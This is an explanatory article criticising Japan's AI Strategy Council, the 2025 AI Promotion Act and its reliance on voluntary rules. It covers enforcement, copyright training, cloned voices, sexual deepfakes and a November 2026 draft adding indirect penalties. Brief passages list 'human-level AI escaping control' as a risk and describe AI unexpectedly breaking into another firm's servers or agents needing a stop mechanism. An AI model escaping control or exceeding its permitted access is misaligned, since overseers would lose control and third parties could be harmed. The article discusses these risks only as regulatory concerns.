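# Criticisms of Japan's AI Strategy Council and its generative AI policy

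## The council, the 2025 AI law and the government's case for voluntary rules

The AI Strategy Council (*AI Senryaku Kaigi*) was a panel of experts that advised Japan's government on artificial intelligence from May 2023 to mid-2025. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The council helped shape Japan's policy on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. That policy relies mostly on soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that the state issues but cannot enforce. Since 2025 Japan has also had an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties.

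Scholars, creators' groups, civil society organisations, opposition parties and foreign observers have criticised this arrangement. They object that nobody can enforce the rules, that creators and victims of faked images get too little protection, and that industry has too much influence. The government has defended its approach since 2023, but on 27 November 2026 one of its panels outlined a draft amendment that would add penalties (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026).

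### From the council to the expert panel

Japan relied on soft law for AI before the council existed. In January 2022 the economy ministry issued voluntary governance guidelines for companies. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a history of the policy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats them as the point when the approach was settled. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and drew attention in Japan to the risks of AI. The government launched the council on 11 May 2023, according to the chronology in Shinnosuke Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a lawyer's guide to the AI bill.

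Fifteen days later the council published a short paper, *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which outlined most of the later policy. The members asked for "guardrails". Developers, providers and users would first assess their own risks, and officials would apply existing law to harms that had already begun to appear. If existing law might be inadequate, the government would consider a response, taking into account what other countries were doing. The members listed leaks of confidential data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, copyright infringement and job losses among the risks. They also wanted a "bold strategy so as not to fall behind", and thought the state's most important task in AI development was to supply computing power and data.

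In June 2023 the council told two ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The result, the AI Guidelines for Business, came out in April 2024 and is still the main practical handbook for companies.

For a few months in 2024, Japan seemed to be moving toward binding rules. In February, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the state. In May, the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. CSIS sees the party's proposal more as an attempt to avoid criticism abroad for inadequate legislation than as a response to harms inside Japan.

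The AI Policy Study Group (*AI Seido Kenkyukai*), a body under the council, first met on 2 August 2024 to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The council adopted the group's draft interim report on 26 December. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba then ordered a bill, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The final version of the interim report followed on 4 February 2025, after a month of public comment, and did not adopt the proposal for special rules on large models.

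In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at CSIS, gives several reasons for Japan's turn toward lighter regulation. Donald Trump had won the US election and repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and European leaders had begun to worry that their own AI law would stifle innovation. In Japan, the ruling party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made any ambitious bill hard to pass. Habuka adds that the safety of advanced models is difficult to assess.

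The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. A new AI Strategic Headquarters first met on 12 September. The AI Strategy Expert Panel, which took over the council's advisory role, first met a week later, again chaired by Matsuo. Under the Headquarters' draft decision, *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), the panel examines the guidelines, investigations and national plan that the Act provides for, and it can set up working groups.

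### What the Act contains

Most of the Act's 28 articles give tasks to the state. Japanese lawyers call this type of statute a basic law, which sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to other laws. The account below follows the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

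Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all other ministers are members. It can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations, and it can ask anyone else to cooperate where it finds a particular need. Its main job is to draft the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopts under Article 18.

The Cabinet adopted the first such plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, since the government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being. Both versions have the same four headings: use AI, create AI, make AI more trustworthy, and work alongside it. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It devotes much more space than the first plan to agentic AI, meaning systems that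 plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It also commits ministries to "responsible agile governance", a cycle of frequent review that extends to the Act itself.

Under Article 13 the state issues guidelines in line with international norms. The Headquarters adopted these guidelines, which are not binding, on 19 December 2025. Under them, developers and businesses should involve senior management in AI governance, explain within reasonable limits where training data came from, work on techniques such as watermarks that identify AI output, plan for breakdowns, and keep talking with data holders. Developers with great social influence should also try to find ways to share returns with data holders.

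Article 7 is the only provision that places duties directly on businesses in general. Under it, a business "is to endeavor" to make active use of AI and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Commentators disagree about the strength of the second duty. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group on data policy, describes it as a non-binding obligation to "endeavor to cooperate". *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a commentary by the law firm One Asia Lawyers, separates the two duties and treats cooperation as the firmer one. The Act's wording supports the law firm's reading. In practice the difference is small, because neither duty carries a penalty.

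Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI trends and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights. Based on this, it gives guidance, advice and information to companies and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The Japanese verb form means the state is expected to do this, and One Asia Lawyers think officials could use the power quite actively.

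If officials look into a harmful AI service and its developer refuses to explain how the system works, the developer has failed in its duty under Article 7. Officials can issue guidance or advice, and can repeat it. They may also be able to publish the company's name. Japanese media reported before the Act passed that the government had this in mind for serious cases, but the Act does not mention it, so the power would have to come from the phrases about providing information and taking other measures. FPF expects publicity to have some effect, given how much Japanese companies care about their reputation.

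The Act gives officials no power to fine a developer, search its offices, order it to change a product or suspend a service. If the developer has broken another law, such as one on fraud or personal data, the authorities can use their powers under that law. The same applies to foreign companies. The Act has no express clause on them, but the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that it covers foreign operators who do business with people or firms in Japan.

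Other jurisdictions went further than Japan. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. South Korea's law allows corrective orders and fines, though the maximum is only 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars).

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions also requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social change, and to take action if needed, but it sets no deadline. When the bill went through the Diet, committees in both houses attached resolutions asking officials not to burden companies with excessive demands for disclosure, but also asking the government to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers appeared that existing law could not handle.

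### The government's case

The fullest statement of the reasoning is the interim report of February 2025, the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025). It starts from the claim that Japan already has law for most of what AI can do wrong. A table in it matches 14 kinds of risk to existing statutes. Some of the entries are these:

| Risk | Existing law in the interim report |
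|---|---|
| Infringing copyright in training or output | Copyright Act |
| Training on personal data without consent | Constitutional right to privacy; personal information law |
| Deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or voices of real people) | Civil Code; Penal Code offences such as defamation and fraud; child pornography law; platform law |
| Biased hiring or staff appraisal | Labour law; Civil Code; disability discrimination law |
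| AI-written computer viruses | Penal Code; unauthorised access law |
| Suicide after absorption in conversations with an AI | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
| Human-level AI escaping control | None |

The study group could cite real cases. One man had put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, which fell under defamation and copyright law. Another person had used generative AI to write a computer virus. Further down the table, the laws fit the harms much less closely. A basic act on suicide prevention sets out public policy, and it is hard to see what it would require of a chatbot company. The table links nearly every listed harm to a Japanese law, but the study group did not examine row by row whether each law gives victims a usable remedy.

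The second argument is that guidelines can keep up with changing technology better than rules with penalties. The study group granted that penalties make a rule easier to enforce. But a rule with penalties has to state clearly what it forbids, which takes time to work out while the technology keeps changing. Such a rule may also hold back the industry. Guidelines can change quickly and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill. The group also saw a middle course, because a statute that sets out companies' duties can have some effect on their conduct even without penalties. The AI Promotion Act follows this idea.

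Recent European experience partly supports the argument. The EU postponed its main obligations for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later, before they had applied. But the amending regulation, in force since July 2026, also bans, from 2 December 2026, apps that digitally undress people. So legislators can tighten or loosen a binding law fairly quickly when they want to.

The study group also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new state rules might lead them to shelve research or new services out of excessive caution. This is plausible, but as CSIS notes, the same trait is the reason to expect voluntary guidelines to work. CSIS adds that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that malicious actors ignore them.

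The study group therefore concluded that, as a general rule, the state should respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with the problem. Any such law should protect rights that truly need it, clearly define what is allowed, and stay neutral between technologies. The group also doubted that a model's size was a good measure of its danger, because smaller models had become very capable.

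The government also worried that Japan was behind in AI investment and use. The Cabinet Office's *AI法案概要*, a one-page outline of the bill, puts private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, against $67.2 billion in the United States. About 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Among companies, 47% in Japan and 85% in the United States used it at work.

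These numbers are why ministers wanted a law that promotes AI. They are weaker evidence against binding rules, since Japan fell behind while it had only soft law. The second AI Basic Plan concedes that the gaps with other growing countries, in both AI use and private investment, had widened by 2025. The Act was fully in force for only four months of that year, so the wider gaps can't be used to judge it.

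The government also cited public distrust of AI in making its case. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought current rules and laws made it safe to use. The 13% was the lowest figure of any country surveyed, but the interim report puts Japan's 77% in the middle of the range. The Cabinet Office's outline makes the 77% look high because it compares Japan only with the United States (67%), Germany (65%) and China (56%). In another survey that the study group cited, of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against criminal and abusive uses of AI, the most common request. If anything, the polling supports a stricter law than the Act, which created no new offence.

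Habuka offers probably the best defence from outside government. In his view, the main danger of AI is that it will increase existing kinds of harm, such as fraud committed with a cloned voice, more than it will create new ones. If he is right, it makes sense to leave each harm to the law and the ministry that already deal with it, since a general AI statute would mostly duplicate them. Habuka therefore finds the interim report's position reasonable and consistent with earlier Japanese policy.

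He attached conditions, though. Start-ups often lack the money and staff to manage risk alone, so the government would have to keep publishing interpretations of the law, methods for testing safety and model contract terms. He wanted an open process to replace the study group's closed discussions. He also warned against a system in which companies that disclose information attract criticism while those that refuse escape it. The Act is exposed to this problem because it relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties for refusal.

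The argument from existing law also depends on being able to identify who caused the harm. In its second AI Basic Plan, the government notes concerns that agentic AI blurs responsibility. It has so far responded with more soft law. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability, which distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that replaces it. The guide interprets current law without changing it, and a court can interpret the law differently.

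## The criticism that the rules cannot be enforced

In March 2025, soon after the Cabinet sent the AI bill to the Diet, an editorial in the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national daily, called the planned rules "lacking in effectiveness". The English version, The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), focuses on what became Article 16, the state's power to investigate harmful cases and give guidance. The newspaper doubted that developers would follow guidance that nobody could enforce. It reported that some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government had decided against them. The Yomiuri urged the Diet to consider strengthening the bill.

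The paper's examples don't quite fit its complaint. Fraudsters had flooded social media with videos in which AI-made copies of famous people promoted fake investments. In a public consultation on energy policy, about 4,000 of 40,000 comments appeared to be written with AI and sent in bulk by opponents of nuclear power. In both cases users of AI were at fault, and no developer had defied the government. Penalties for developers who ignore guidance would affect such users only indirectly, by pushing companies to build products that refuse these requests.

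Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University who sat on the AI Policy Study Group, drew the group's attention to automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a benefit payment. In his lecture *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), he argued that hiring software often relies on correlations that nobody has shown to be causal. One of his examples is the finding that applicants called Jared who played lacrosse in high school will succeed at work. Outsiders can't check such findings because vendors treat their methods as trade secrets.

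Hirano also described two American court cases. In Houston, a school district dismissed teachers, or declined to renew their contracts, after an algorithm gave them the lowest rating. The supplier kept the source code secret from both the teachers and the district. In 2017 a federal court took the view that the process violated the teachers' right to due process because they could not reproduce their scores. In Michigan, the unemployment agency used software to decide which claimants had committed fraud, and by Hirano's account 93% of the software's findings were wrong.

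The Houston case helps explain why a power to compel disclosure matters, although Hirano did not ask for fines in the lecture. Even the customer could not find out how the product worked, and Article 16 would not let a Japanese official force the vendor to explain it. Hirano pointed to the EU's AI Act as an alternative. The Act strictly regulates AI in hiring and education, and in principle bans software that infers people's emotions at work or at school.

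### Whether companies cooperated

One reply to these critics is that Japanese companies will want to avoid bad publicity, as FPF expects. A ministry can also make compliance with its voluntary guidelines a condition of a subsidy, and a customer can write them into a contract, so that a supplier who ignores them risks a lawsuit. These methods work best on companies that want public money or depend on large Japanese customers. They have much less effect on a foreign developer that sells the same service on the same terms everywhere.

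Another reply is that the government always left room for stricter rules. In February 2025 the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group recommended starting with guidance and advice, then continuing to study what further rules future risks might require. The Act's review clause gave that study a legal basis. The reform working group, which is now drafting changes to the Act, first met on 28 October 2026, less than 14 months after the Act came fully into force.

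The group began with doubts about Article 16. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the meeting based on minutes that leave out the speakers' names. Members thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some respects and not in others, and one opinion was that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Members also asked whether the state could demand reports when harm was only likely, since Article 16 deals with cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed. Another comment was that industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover the development and testing of models.

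Three weeks later, the working group recorded in an outline of its conclusions that the state had carried out surveys under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, 日本時事新聞 reported. This is probably the critics' best evidence, since cooperating is the only thing companies are asked to do under the Act when officials investigate.

The group did not, however, identify the businesses or the surveys, so outsiders cannot tell how common refusal was or how much it mattered. It is also unclear whether the companies were Japanese. If they were all foreign, the study group's belief that Japanese companies take compliance seriously could still be right. The outline did not publicly name the companies, so the case does not test how well public naming works.

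A panel of the ruling LDP had also pressed for a stronger power, asking in April 2026 for penalties on companies that ignore official requests for information. But the party does not seem to have wanted strict regulation in general. In May its subcommittee on AI and web3 published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which proposes three changes of outlook, including one from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

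### The November 2026 draft

Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group's first meeting that the problem was no longer a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related rules. Officials presented a first draft of the changes two days later.

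Officials first decided how much the law should cover. They divided AI systems by whether they were above a certain level of capability, and risks by whether they were "specific risks". They saw a strong need for binding law only where highly capable AI meets a specific risk, and left the other three combinations to existing laws and guidelines.

In its outline of 18 November, the working group warned that people might use AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and that AI might behave in unexpected ways and seriously disrupt society. The group argued that worries about such harms had grown since the start of 2026. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill itself. Jiji Press, in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News, said the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

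The Japanese news agency Kyodo also covered the draft, and the Chinese technology site IT Home published a summary of Kyodo's report on 29 November. Together with the earlier outline, these reports show how the new rules would work:

1. A company comes under the rules if its AI service is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, and if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. Those who only use AI are exempt.
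2. The company must take safety measures. Its AI should refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, for example. The company must also prevent unexpected actions, such as the AI breaking into another firm's servers.
3. The company must report serious incidents to the government, and must provide information when the government demands it.
4. If the government considers the safety measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
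5. If the company ignores the recommendation, the government can order it to act.
6. If the company defies the order, it faces a penalty. It can also face one for failing to report.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect". A company that neglects its safety measures breaks its duty under the law, but it is penalized only if it also refuses to deal with the government. Kyodo had reported a similar aim before the outline appeared. According to IT Home's summary of that report, the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk to it.

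This design avoids the study group's objection that a rule with penalties has to state clearly what it forbids. It is hard to list in advance every safety measure a new model will need. With an order, the government can tell one company exactly what to fix before any penalty applies.

The penalties may come too late. Suppose a provider tests a model carelessly, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's network. If the provider then reports the incident and follows the government's recommendations, it faces no penalty under the new rules, however much damage the attack did. Victims would have to rely on other laws. At the working group's first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the outline rejects direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI.

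The group also left several details open. Its outline did not set the type of penalty or a maximum, and it did not define the level of capability at which the rules start to apply. For comparison, officials gave the group figures from abroad, based on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| | EU | California and other US states |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations |
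| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros | 1 million US dollars |

One comment at the first meeting was that models will need less computing power over time to reach a given ability, so Japan should also measure what models can do. Capability tests would be a better guide to danger, but a company can count calculations more easily than it can predict a test result. Members also warned that companies may hold back if they can't tell whether a rule applies to them. The outline would give a larger role to the AI Safety Institute, a state body that already evaluates models, though the group has not settled how large.

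Many Japanese companies build products on other firms' models. The working group thinks the original provider should be responsible for safety in such cases. It advises caution about placing the same duties on a company that only adds an already regulated model to its own product. It may also exempt specialised services whose design makes them low-risk.

### What the draft leaves to voluntary rules

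The working group sees no need to change Japan's basic policy of promoting AI and considers a single law covering all AI risks inappropriate. Most of the harms in the earlier criticism would therefore be handled as they are now. The fake investment videos that worried the Yomiuri are outside the three categories of risk. The hiring software in Hirano's lecture is also outside them, unless it causes disruption on a much larger scale.

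The government is revising its guidelines again to address these other risks. The communications ministry began work on 30 October on a new version of the AI Guidelines for Business, planned for March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It will cover AI agents and AI that controls robots and other machines. The ministry proposes separate lists of precautions for developers, providers and users, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and being able to stop it when something goes wrong. Following the guidelines remains voluntary. If a company ignores them by giving an agent too much access, and the agent deletes a customer's records, the proposed penalties would probably not apply.

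The draft may not solve the non-cooperation that the working group used to justify it. The new power to demand information covers serious harm, or the threat of it, from highly capable AI. The group did not say which surveys the businesses had refused to answer, so it is impossible to know whether the new power would have covered them. A company that refused to answer questions about, say, a biased hiring tool would still face no penalty.

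The LDP panel's request in April concerned companies that ignore requests for information. The November draft meets that request for the providers it covers, and also adds a duty to take safety measures and a power to issue orders. For other companies, the government would still depend on Article 16 and the companies' willingness to answer.

### What AI companies asked for

The working group heard from six AI companies on 11 November, a week before it produced its outline. 日本時事新聞 described the written submissions of three of them.

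Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by AI developers "insufficient" and supported clear, binding rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models. It proposed legal duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. Anthropic would have to follow such rules itself, which makes its support somewhat more credible. But it also asked for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would satisfy several countries, which would save it money. It wanted reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme that Japan helped to start, to count towards any legal duty.

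Google was more cautious, advising against a "rigid approach" and asking the government not to impose requirements that companies must meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, whatever its size or home country, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

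SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. The company's main concern was fairness between domestic and foreign companies. It argued that if the rules did not work against services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

The outline matches many of these requests. The working group wants to align Japan's rules with those of other countries, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate paperwork. It did not adopt all of Google's requests, since it wants the government to be able to collect information when serious harm threatens as well as after it has happened. The provisions it listed for the new law also do not include Anthropic's six-monthly reports.

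The group agreed with SB Intuitions that the law should "naturally" cover any service used to a certain extent in Japan, including those of foreign companies. Enforcing the law against these companies is harder than applying it to them on paper. Large American developers with offices in Tokyo will probably answer an official order because they have a business to protect there. A developer with no staff or assets in Japan can ignore one much more easily. Enforcement is harder still for open-weight models, because the government may not know who developed them, a point raised at the working group's first meeting.

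## The criticism that creators and victims of deepfakes are poorly protected

The November 2026 draft leaves copyright, cloned voices and sexual deepfakes to other laws. So creators and victims depend mainly on the Copyright Act, the Civil Code and the Penal Code, and on official guidance on how these laws apply to AI.

### What Article 30-4 allows

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let people use a work without permission if their purpose is neither to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and this covers much AI training. Companies can rely on the exception for commercial products. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the type and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it.

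The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published its reading of Article 30-4 in 2024. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites this "General Understanding" as the document that clarifies how the exception applies to training. Article 30-4 normally covers a developer who copies millions of pictures so that a model can learn what cats and trees look like. But a developer who trains a model on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce them needs permission, because enjoyment is part of the purpose. A standard example of unreasonable harm is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Copying an artist's style is not infringement in itself, because copyright protects expression, not ideas.

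So the law does not allow all training, although people sometimes assume it does. But the agency's reading does not bind the courts, and whether training is legal depends largely on what the developer intended, which an illustrator usually cannot find out.

### Consent, payment and disclosure

JASRAC, the main body that collects royalties for Japanese songwriters, complained in July 2023 that free use of works for commercial AI would let developers profit from creators' labour without paying. Other groups have since made more specific demands, and several presented their views to a government study group on intellectual property in April 2026, according to the group's minutes (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026).

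CODA, an anti-piracy body for Japanese film, anime, music and publishing companies, has asked that AI companies get permission before training on its members' works. The commercial broadcasters' association told the IP study group that permission should be a basic premise when companies develop AI whose output people will enjoy as they do other creative works. It also wanted AI companies to avoid websites whose owners have objected to training.

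Three publishers' associations were mainly concerned about payment. They accepted that AI has to learn from existing works, as people do. But they feared that large amounts of AI output would replace the originals and that nobody would be able to earn a living from creating new works, so they wanted developers to buy licences. Article 30-4 makes such licences hard to negotiate. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (NSK) pointed out that companies have little reason to sign a contract when they can collect articles without one.

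NSK also wanted companies to disclose enough for publishers to identify which datasets the companies had used. Its members use a standard file called robots.txt to block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but NSK said that some crawlers ignore the file or hide their identity, and that some AI companies get the articles from a third party. The record industry's international body asked for more detail, including the web address each recording came from and the date the developer took it.

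Disclosure may matter most of the three, because creators need it to enforce the rights they already have. The publishers said many rightsholders give up because a lawsuit costs too much and it is hard to prove that an AI company used their work. Some artists have closed their social media accounts or deleted their posts to keep their work out of training data, according to comments the government received.

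The software industry disagreed. BSA, which represents business software companies, told the study group that its members train lawfully under Article 30-4 and that new demands would make the law less predictable. It also argued that models store statistical patterns, not the training data, so nobody can trace an output to one web page. Eleven Japanese AI start-ups added that crawlers typically start from a site's front page and follow links, without automatically recording a list of every address.

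BSA's technical argument is right about tracing outputs, but a creator can also ask whether a particular site was in the training data, which a developer can answer from its records rather than from the model. The start-ups' objection is more relevant, though they conceded that a developer could find the addresses in the crawler's logs. The real dispute is over how much record-keeping developers should have to pay for.

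### The Sora 2 dispute

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions. Users soon made many videos with Japanese anime characters. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, gave more detail on television six days later, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The government wanted OpenAI to get rightsholders' approval before using their characters, instead of using them until the owners objected. It also wanted a way to pay rightsholders, and deletion on request. Taira said OpenAI had complied with the deletion request.

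On 27 October CODA wrote to OpenAI, asking it to stop training on CODA members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to the members' complaints. CODA had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on them. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and that a company cannot escape liability by offering to stop later.

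CODA also argued that copying works during training may itself be infringement when the tool then reproduces those works. This fits the agency's 2024 interpretation that Article 30-4 does not cover training partly aimed at enjoyment. But CODA was using the videos to infer what OpenAI had done. Close resemblance is good evidence that a work was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the developer meant to reproduce it.

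The dispute ended without a ruling on that point. On 27 March 2026 OpenAI told CODA that it was closing the Sora 2 app and the version for other software developers. CODA's *OpenAI 社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026) calls the closure a milestone in CODA's efforts but does not give OpenAI's reason for it. It also warns that other companies had begun to offer similar services. CODA planned to investigate such services from the 2026 financial year under a contract from the economy ministry.

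The government's request probably helped rightsholders get videos taken down. There is much less evidence that they were asked for consent or paid as a result, and the government would have to make new requests for each new service. CODA told the IP study group in April that negotiating with American AI developers was like a Little League team playing a Major League one. It expected that the developers would soon refuse to negotiate at all.

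### The disclosure code

The government adopted a disclosure code for generative AI in August 2026. It covers companies that develop generative AI or offer it to the public, including foreign companies whose services are available in Japan. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* sets out three principles:

| Who gets the information | What the company should disclose | Conditions |
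|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the company's website | An outline of the model, its training data, its crawlers and its measures to protect intellectual property | None |
| People taking or preparing legal action to protect their rights in creative works | Whether the training data included a web address they name | They must use the answer only for the purpose they state |
| Users who have generated something with the AI | Whether the training data included a web address with identical or similar content | They must supply the output and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings |

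Companies can withhold trade secrets and security information under all three principles. The code also follows a "comply or explain" rule, so a company can decline to follow a principle if it gives its reasons. A company that does neither faces no penalty. The Cabinet Office publishes a list of the companies that accept the code, with links to their statements, but it neither checks the statements nor answers questions from outsiders about them.

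If a manga artist finds AI images that look like her work and is preparing to sue, she can send the AI company her web page's address and ask whether its crawler covered that site. But the code does not generally let her ask whether her drawings were in the training data. If the company took them from a pirate site she doesn't know about, it can truthfully answer that her page was not included. CODA and NSK had both asked for the code to allow the wider question, but a footnote in the final text rules it out.

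The government received 2,161 comments on an earlier draft of the code and then softened it in several places. Officials described the changes to the IP study group on 18 August. They had added protection for security information, stated plainly that the code was not legally binding, and exempted some specialised services with little risk of infringement. A company could now satisfy the second and third principles by showing that disclosure was technically impossible. Officials also tightened the code in one place by dropping an exception for open-source software that both companies and rightsholders had questioned.

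Most of the creators' groups supported the code but doubted that it would work. The broadcasters pointed out that it had no legal force and no body to review compliance. NSK wanted the government to press large foreign companies to follow the code, and to legislate quickly if they did not improve. The record industry worried that companies would withhold information by calling it a trade secret, since each company decides for itself what counts as one.

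Atsushi Okada, a member of the study group, raised what seems to be the biggest problem, which is that the second principle relies on a company voluntarily giving information to someone who may be about to sue it. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies in many industries, had made the same point in April. Officials replied that the company that trained the model will not always be the defendant, and that AI companies abroad had sometimes disclosed data without a court order. They accepted that legislation might be necessary if the voluntary approach failed.

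Some companies had the opposite worry, that the code would become compulsory in practice. BSA feared that the published list and any link to government contracts would have this effect. That could happen if ministries and large customers refuse to deal with companies that are not on the list, though so far the code does not require them to. The government planned to start taking companies' declarations around autumn 2026, according to Automaton's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, so there is little experience by which to judge the code.

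### Cloned voices

Voice actors have a different problem, because copyright does not protect a voice as such. A group of them gave evidence to a Justice Ministry panel on 28 May 2026. In their statement, *声優の被害状況と声の保護に必要な対策* (2026), they objected to people training models on their voices without permission and publishing the imitations, for example as songs the actors never sang, but said they did not reject generative AI itself. They warned that Japan could become a mere supplier of training material. Yuki Kaji, one of the actors at the hearing, runs a voice AI business.

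The Justice Ministry presented a draft report on 13 July and published the final version on 7 August. Jiji Press' *Japan to Protect Rights of Voices over Generative AI Use* (2026) noted that no Japanese court had yet ruled on rights in a voice, so the panel worked from Supreme Court cases about names and pictures. The ministry's summary of the report (2026) describes two rights. The right of publicity protects the commercial value of a famous person's name, face or voice. A personal right protects anyone against improper use of their face or voice.

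In one of the panel's examples, someone uses AI to imitate a well-known singer performing another artist's song, posts the recording on social media and earns money from it. The panel thought this would violate the singer's right of publicity. The singer could claim damages, perhaps based on what a licence would have cost, and ask both the uploader and the platform to remove the recording. The singer might still have a claim if the uploader made no money. An ordinary impressionist would usually not violate this right, because the audience comes for the impressionist's own skill.

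The report helps less with training, which was central to the actors' complaint. Some panel members thought training a model on a particular actor's voice to reproduce it could violate the right of publicity, but others doubted it. The panel did agree that a company probably violates the right if it charges for an AI tool and advertises how easily the tool imitates famous people.

In its guide to the draft, *声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026), the Japan Actors Union warned members that using a voice without permission is not always illegal, since the purpose, context, commercial use and seriousness of the harm all matter. An actor with hundreds of imitations online would still have to pursue them through removal requests or lawsuits. The government's intellectual property plan for 2026 calls for further discussion of whether new legislation is needed, including changes to the unfair competition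 law.

### Sexual deepfakes

Several criminal laws can apply to sexual deepfakes, but the Diet wrote them to address other harms. Publishing a fake nude of a real woman can be defamation if it damages her reputation. Prosecutors can bring that charge only if she files a complaint, and their case is weaker if the image is clearly labelled as fake. The Penal Code also bans distributing obscene material, but that offence protects public morals rather than the person shown, and it may not cover an image with the genitals blurred. The 2014 law on revenge porn deals with genuine private images, so it usually doesn't cover a real face on an artificial body. None of these laws makes it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult and keep it private.

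The child pornography law is stricter, but it protects only real children. It can cover an altered photograph if the image still shows an identifiable, existing child. It generally does not cover an image of a child who does not exist, however realistic, though distributing such an image may still break the obscenity law. People who see the law's purpose as protecting actual victims may accept this gap, while those who worry that realistic images feed demand for abuse, or make it harder for police to find real victims, have reason to want it closed.

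The Diet knew about the problem when it passed the AI Promotion Act. On 27 May 2025 the Upper House's Cabinet Committee attached a supplementary resolution that singled out deepfake pornography, especially images made from pictures of children. The committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims, press websites harder to remove illegal images and make it easier for victims to file complaints. It also asked officials to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results. The resolution did not create an offence or set a deadline.

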